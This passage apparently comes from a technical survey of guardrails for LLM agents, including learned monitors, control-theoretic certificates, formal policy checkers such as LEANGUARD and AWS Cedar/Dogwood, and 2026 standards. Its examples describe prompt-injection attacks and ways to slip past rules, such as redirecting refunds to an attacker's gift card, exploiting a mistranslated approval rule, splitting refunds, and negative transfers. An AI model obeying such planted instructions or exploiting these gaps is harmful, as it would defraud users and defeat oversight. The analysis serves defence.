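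A negative V means that failure is unavoidable. Calculating V exactly is impractical for an agent that reads text, so a Llama model with one billion parameters learns to estimate it through trial and error. The same model serves as the monitor, which predicts whether failure can still be avoided after an action, and as the fallback, which chooses the replacement action.

On the driving task, ReGuard failed in 18.8% of runs, compared with 13.2% for a filter with direct access to the car's true position and 68.2% for GPT-4o prompted to act as a filter. ReGuard's monitor recognised only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover. In a Simplex system, the proof must rule out the monitor missing such actions. Pandya and colleagues state that they offer no formal guarantee, though they suggest that statistical methods could add a probabilistic one after training.

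The learned model has practical advantages, since one trained guardrail improved the driving of three different agents without access to their weights. But the hand-written margin cannot give it a guarantee, because the decision also depends on a learned estimate. ReGuard also reads the text of the shop's page, so anyone who can write to that page may be able to influence the guardrail as well as the agent.

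Enforcing the budget in the shopping test doesn't require learning. The agent could remove up to five items before checkout and had to get the cart under $50. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. Ordinary code can add up the prices and refuse every purchase above $50. Learning is more useful for deciding which items the user would miss least.

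### A Lyapunov certificate for choosing from a catalogue

Prinos, Brush and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Agentic Control*, apply control theory to a software system. Their agent configures endpoint detection and response, the programs that watch a company's computers for signs of an attack. A language model chooses the agent's actions, although Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, cites the work as anonymous and describes its mechanism as a deterministic policy with a Lyapunov certificate. The deterministic parts are the tools that analyse possible attacks and the code that restricts the model to a finite catalogue of configuration changes.

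A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from its desired state and can show that the system settles there. If the target level of a tank is 5, one such function is V = (level − 5)². A controller that halves the distance to the target at each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value, so the level settles at 5. A barrier function shows that the system stays within its limits. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) includes both among the certificates that safety arguments for such systems rest on.

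Prinos and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify that an attacker's disturbances cause only bounded deviations in their model of the defence. This holds for any controller and any attacker that choose from the catalogues. They also checked the claims on 282 attack graphs, which map how an intruder could move through a real company's network. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the controller, the attacker's expected payoff was 59% lower than with a simple program that always took the best immediate step. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 found worse defences but stayed within the catalogue.

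Horizon3 (2026), a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the paper, reports that no model chose an action outside the catalogue in more than 420 deployments. If the code enforces the catalogue, no model could have done so, and the result is not evidence about the models. The certificate limits which settings the agent can change and how the defence responds to catalogued attacks. It does not prove that automatic changes are safe in live networks, although the company presents the research as proof of this. An intruder may use a route that is missing from the graph, and a permitted change may stop employees' software from working.

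The proof is possible because the consequences of each catalogued action follow fixed rules inside the model of the network. Paul could not obtain a similar certificate for software that chooses which prompt and examples to give a language model, because the system being controlled is then the language model itself, and its responses are partly random. Paul instead tested whether the average reward stayed level or rose across 60 tasks, and it fell slightly in three of four runs.

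### Why an email has no measurable distance to danger

A barrier function needs a number that falls as danger approaches. For a tank level or a voltage, a sensor supplies that number. The limit means the same thing every day, and a small change in the reading corresponds to a small change in risk. Physics also limits how far the reading can move in one step. A filter can reduce the command, as it did when it cut the tank's rise from 1.2 to 0.5.

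Limits on physical commands rely on properties that emails lack. Changing one letter in an address can send a message to a stranger instead of the user's manager, so the number of changed letters does not measure the danger. The same attachment may be harmless for one reader and a serious leak for another. An agent can go from no violation to a complete one in a single call, with no intermediate readings for a filter to act on. A filter also cannot reduce an email's risk proportionally by sending only part of it.

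Some effects of office work are measurable, such as money spent or messages sent. With a budget of $1,000 and γ = 0.25, a barrier condition would limit the first payment to $250 and the second to $187.50. A simple cap on total spending works just as well, because money has no momentum that could carry spending past the limit. Neither rule checks whether the payee is genuine.

Researchers have tried to learn a measure of distance for text. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity as barrier functions and steers the model away from regions they mark as unsafe. Even perfect steering only keeps the classifier's score on the safe side, and an attacker can look for harmful text that the classifier scores as safe. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) proves its guarantee for an idealised model that changes continuously, but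 its algorithm works in discrete steps. The paper does not certify the error this introduces, and it leaves applying the method to a real model such as GPT-2 for future work.

The facts that code can check about an email are mostly yes-or-no, such as whether the recipient is on a list. Ray proves which rules about such facts a deterministic gate can enforce exactly, but takes the facts as given.

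## Policies written in logic: who writes them and who checks them

A gate that decides on yes-or-no facts needs rules for which combinations of facts permit an action. Most companies already have such rules, written in prose in their staff manuals. Developers often copy the manual into the system prompt and rely on the model to follow it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examined this arrangement at a simulated airline help desk, where some tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had raised an error.

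In 2024, *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* proposed writing an agent's security rules in a formal language and having code check each action against them before it runs. Some newer systems add mathematical proofs. These proofs require rules written in logic, so a person or a model first has to translate the policy manual into that form.

### How LEANGUARD checks a tool call

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, a paper from November, write policies in the proof checker Lean, which is also a programming language. In their main example, a shop's customer wants to exchange an item and owes the difference in price. An instruction planted in a tool's output tells the agent to charge the difference to the attacker's gift card. LEANGUARD handles the resulting call in four steps:

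1. The model proposes an ordinary tool call. It never writes rules, proofs or approval records.
2. An adapter, written for that shop, reads the facts from the shop's own database. Text in a tool's output does not count as evidence, so the planted note cannot establish that the customer agreed.
3. Compiled rules evaluate these facts together with a log of earlier events.
4. If the rules allow the call, it runs. Otherwise the agent receives the failed rules and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

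Here the call fails because the customer has not confirmed it and the gift card is not on the account.

A permit makes a type of action possible, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules the action out. LEANGUARD allows a call only if

(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no applicable forbid holds) ∧ (no error occurred)

The last condition stops missing data from counting as approval. Without it, a rule that an order must not be cancelled might pass because the order's status was missing.

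Rules can also refer to the past. The operator ONCE means that something happened earlier, so an instruction to look up an order before changing it becomes ONCE(the agent read this order). A rule can limit the operator to a time window or to events about the same order or customer.

When developers build the policy, Lean checks a proof that the evaluating code agrees with the policy's logical definition for every possible history. At each call, the code runs without any further proof. The proof rules out bugs in the evaluator, but the adapter, the rules and the records of customers' consent remain in the trusted computing base. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and some of its records were wrong. For example, one approval omitted the customer's payment limit.

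### What LEANGUARD blocked

The main tests used τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms. A model drafted rules from the benchmark's manuals and people corrected them, producing 45 rules for 43 tools. Across 1,390 runs with five Qwen models, unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that these rules forbid. With LEANGUARD they executed none, but this was guaranteed because LEANGUARD enforces the same rules that define a violation.

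For a more independent measure, a language model judged the runs against the original manuals. It found violations in 9.7% of runs without LEANGUARD and 6.5% with LEANGUARD and its hints. Some of the remaining cases were the judge's mistakes, and others involved requirements missing from the formal rules, such as collecting all the items a customer wants to exchange before making the exchange.

Sankar and colleagues give no overall rate of false blocks, but their counts suggest a minimum of about one in seven. Of 1,702 stopped calls, 164 broke only two rules that were stricter than the manuals, and another 72 failed because of faults in the adapter. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LEANGUARD, 68.9% when it simply refused calls and 70.9% when it added hints. The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% could be chance, although retail tasks alone lost 7.9 points.

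LEANGUARD reduced completion of legitimate tasks much more on DTap, a security benchmark, where the test policy gave agents permission only to read. Completion fell from 53.1% to 12.5% overall and stayed at about 75% only in telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely change any data. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.9% of cases instead of 57.9%, and indirect attacks in 3.8% instead of 22.3%. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the harm was in the agent's reply, such as a manipulated diagnosis, and LEANGUARD had allowed no call that changed data.

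The paper times a search for repairs, but not an ordinary check. In this search, Lean looks for a small change to a refused call and proves that the policy allows the changed version. The search found a repair for 88 of 252 refusals caused by wrong argument values, in a median of 2 milliseconds per refusal. Most of these repairs changed a refund's destination to the original payment method. The search ran on recorded refusals, so no agent received a repair.

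### A solver for every action

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) presented "proof-constrained actions". At each call, code turns the proposed action into a formula, and a solver tests whether that formula, the current state and a set of human-written rules can all be true together. If they can't, the action does not run.

In one test, an agent may transfer up to $500 a day. With o for the total sent, ℓ for the limit and p for the agent's privilege level, the rules are

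o ≤ ℓ

(ℓ ≠ 500) → (p ≥ 10)

If the agent has sent $300 and proposes another $250, o would be 550, which violates the first rule. The agent's privilege level is 1, so the second rule prevents it from raising the limit first.

With the five models that produced valid runs, the system stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate transfer. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, while a language model acting as judge took about 15 seconds. Wu and colleagues present these small scenarios as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a benchmark.

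Neither published rule requires a transfer to be positive. Unless other code rejected it, a "transfer" of −$1,000 would reduce the recorded total to −$1,000 and allow $1,500 of real payments. The paper's proof for this example assumes that the total never falls.

The solver's check is also too weak in general. It tests whether the action can be consistent with the rules, but safety requires that the action cannot break them. The two conditions are equivalent if the formula fixes every value. But if a transfer is in a foreign currency and the formula leaves out the exchange rate, the check passes if the transfer complies at some rate, even if it breaks the rules at the actual one. Having the solver search for a violation, and allowing the action only if none exists, would solve this problem.

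### One refund rule, from sentence to decision

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a platform for running agents called Bedrock AgentCore. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses the example of a bank's customer-service agent. One of the bank's rules is that refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval of the same charge within the previous 30 minutes. A model translates this into Dogwood, AWS's policy language. In the notation used for LEANGUARD, the result for a charge c and an amount a is

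forbid refund(c, a) if a > 500 and not ONCE[30 min] approved(c)

This rule only restricts refunds; a separate rule permits them, up to $2,500 between 9:00 and 17:00. Suppose a supervisor approves charge A at 10:00. The table treats each proposal separately.

| Time | Proposed refund | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | $400 for charge B | Allow | The amount is not above $500 |
| 10:10 | $620 for charge A | Allow | The approval is 10 minutes old |
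| 10:12 | $2,400 for charge B | Deny | Nobody has approved charge B |
| 10:40 | $620 for charge A | Deny | The approval is 40 minutes old |

### A mistranslation that passes every check

Now suppose the model leaves out the link between the two charge numbers:

forbid refund(c, a) if a > 500 and not ONCE[30 min] approved(any charge)

The decision at 10:12 changes to "allow", and the agent refunds $2,400 for charge B based on an approval for charge A. An attacker who has planted an instruction to refund charge B only has to wait for a supervisor to approve something else.

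Automatic checks would not detect the mistake. The formula is grammatical and refers only to tools and fields that exist. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes further checks for Cedar, the simpler language that Dogwood builds on. These checks find rules that can never apply, rules that allow everything and rules that cancel each other out. The faulty refund rule has none of these defects, since it still blocks large refunds whenever there has been no recent approval. LEANGUARD's theorem would still hold, because the evaluator would correctly apply the formula it was given.

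As with MENTOR's formulas, a proof shows that an action satisfies the formula, but not that the formula matches what the bank meant. AWS acknowledges this limit and leaves the document's owner to judge whether it does.

Even the correct translation has gaps, which come from the original sentence. The approval applies to a charge but not to an amount, so a supervisor who expected a refund of $620 could have approved one of $2,400 unless the refund tool compares the refund with the charge. The agent can also avoid approval by splitting a refund. Another of the bank's rules allows three refunds per account per hour, so the agent could refund $1,500 without approval in three refunds of exactly $500. LEANGUARD closes the first gap by tying each confirmation to the exact arguments of one call and accepting it only once.

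### Three ways to write a policy

| Author | What joins the trusted computing base |
|---|---|
| A person, in advance | That person's knowledge of the tools and of possible attacks |
| A model, for each task | The model, every time it writes a policy, and the wording of the user's request |
| A model drafts and a person reviews | The reviewer, and every mistake in the draft that the reviewer misses |

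Dropped conditions like the one in the refund rule are common in unreviewed translations. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, gave a model 372 access rules in prose. With a single prompt, the model produced a correct policy for 15.3% of them. A longer process, which split each rule into parts and tested the resulting code, reached 50.3%. Some failures were harmless, because a policy also had to pass a style checker to count as correct. But with the single prompt, the model mistranslated 62.5% of prohibitions and dropped the condition from 60% of rules that depend on ownership. Such policies compile without errors and can give people access they should not have. The longer process fixed the ownership rules but still got one in eight prohibitions wrong, although the paper claims elsewhere that no such errors remained.

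Code can repair some bad drafts without a reviewer. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn the airline manual from τ²-bench into 79 candidate rules. Only 10 survived automatic checks and a vote among repeated drafts. One candidate required authentication before any action, which blocked the tools that authenticate the customer and would have stopped every conversation at the start. Simple checks catch rules that cannot work, but they miss working rules that are weaker than the clauses they came from. In a test with a travel agent, one such rule let an attacker add a calendar entry.

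Rules written entirely by people are not clearly better than a model's. Yu and colleagues compared their model's surviving rules with 16 hand-written ones and found only one statistically significant difference, which favoured the model's rules. The sample was too small to show that the two sets were equally good. People leave gaps too. For example, Bhattarai and Vu's example policy did not specify who must approve declassification.

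Progent, the best-studied system in which a model writes a policy for each task, can tailor permissions to the user's request. Its developers report that 1.0% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded with model-written policies and none with hand-written ones. Yu and colleagues ran the model-written version on the banking tasks with a smaller open model, and compared it with their own rules:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed |
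|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent, a policy for each task | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, rules from a policy document | 0% | 70.8% |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent involved two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the recipient's account, so a policy based on the request could not restrict which account received the money. NOMOS allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before. This rule stopped the attacks, but for one of the two requests it also blocked the genuine payment, because the account number appeared only in the bill.

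Sankar and colleagues also tested Progent on customer service, where the rules come from the company rather than the user's request. Calls that broke their formal rules took effect in 2.6% of runs with Progent and 2.0% without any guard, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Environment Steering* (2026) adds a human check to policies for single tasks, but says some of its policies will probably still be too strict and others too permissive.

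When a person reviews drafts, it is still unclear how many mistakes they miss. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested a way to direct the reviewer's attention. A model and fixed checks compared 714 sentences with their translations and sent 73 to a person. These contained 24 of the 31 real errors, so seven would have gone into force without review. A second model found 94.6% of the errors that the researchers had inserted, but with the same fixed checks it found only 26 of the 31 real ones (84%). Tests with artificial mistakes may therefore overstate how well such checks work.

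Translation errors are hard to measure because, as *AutoCedar* (2026) points out, existing collections of prose rules come without correct formal versions. For 200 test cases, the paper instead started from a formal policy and asked a model to describe it in prose. These descriptions are probably clearer than a real company manual.

### Products and standards in 2026

AWS now sells a product that enforces rules outside the model. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its release on 3 March. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against Cedar policies. Customers can write these policies themselves or have a model translate them from prose. The gateway blocks any request that no policy permits and hides tools that the agent could never use under the current policies.

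Cedar evaluates each request by itself, so it cannot express the refund rule's condition about an earlier approval. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that AWS had released Dogwood as open source to cover sequences of actions. But Dogwood's history covers only one session, so it cannot enforce a daily limit on a customer with several sessions open. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the company's customers can also run a policy in a mode that only records its decisions. This helps them find requests the policy would wrongly block, but the policy prevents nothing until they switch to enforcement.

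These products are already combining fixed rules with learned judgement. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), policies have been able to use the results of AWS's content filters since June. In the bank example, a Dogwood rule rejects a dispute if a filter returns at least 20% confidence that the description contains a Social Security number. The filter is therefore part of the trusted computing base for that rule, as the labeller is in MENTOR.

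Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, also from June, defines eight points in an agent's run at which the application consults a policy, including before and after each tool call. The same policy file works with different agent frameworks, and the specification sets out what happens if a check fails to run. The application supplies the policy's information about earlier calls and approvals, so an error in those records can lead to a wrong decision. The specification also accepts evidence from classifiers and language models.

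The software-security organisation OWASP has a separate project with the same initials, the Agent Control Standard. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes it as a common way for agent platforms to expose "hooks", points where outside software can enforce a policy. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) write in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that this software, the Guardian, can allow, deny, modify, escalate or defer an action. They add that the hooks do not determine where a process needs a check.

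The standard was at version 0.1.0 in June. Pillar Security, a company involved in the project, says the standard defines the interface and leaves the implementation to each vendor. A vendor could therefore follow the standard and still use a language model as the Guardian.

In its June brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends limits outside the agent's reasoning loop. It also suggests adding classifiers, because deterministic controls alone may not achieve the right balance between security and usefulness. The Forum warns that access controls in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, depend on how carefully developers implement them. The brief surveys emerging practices, so it does not oblige the Forum's members to adopt any of them.
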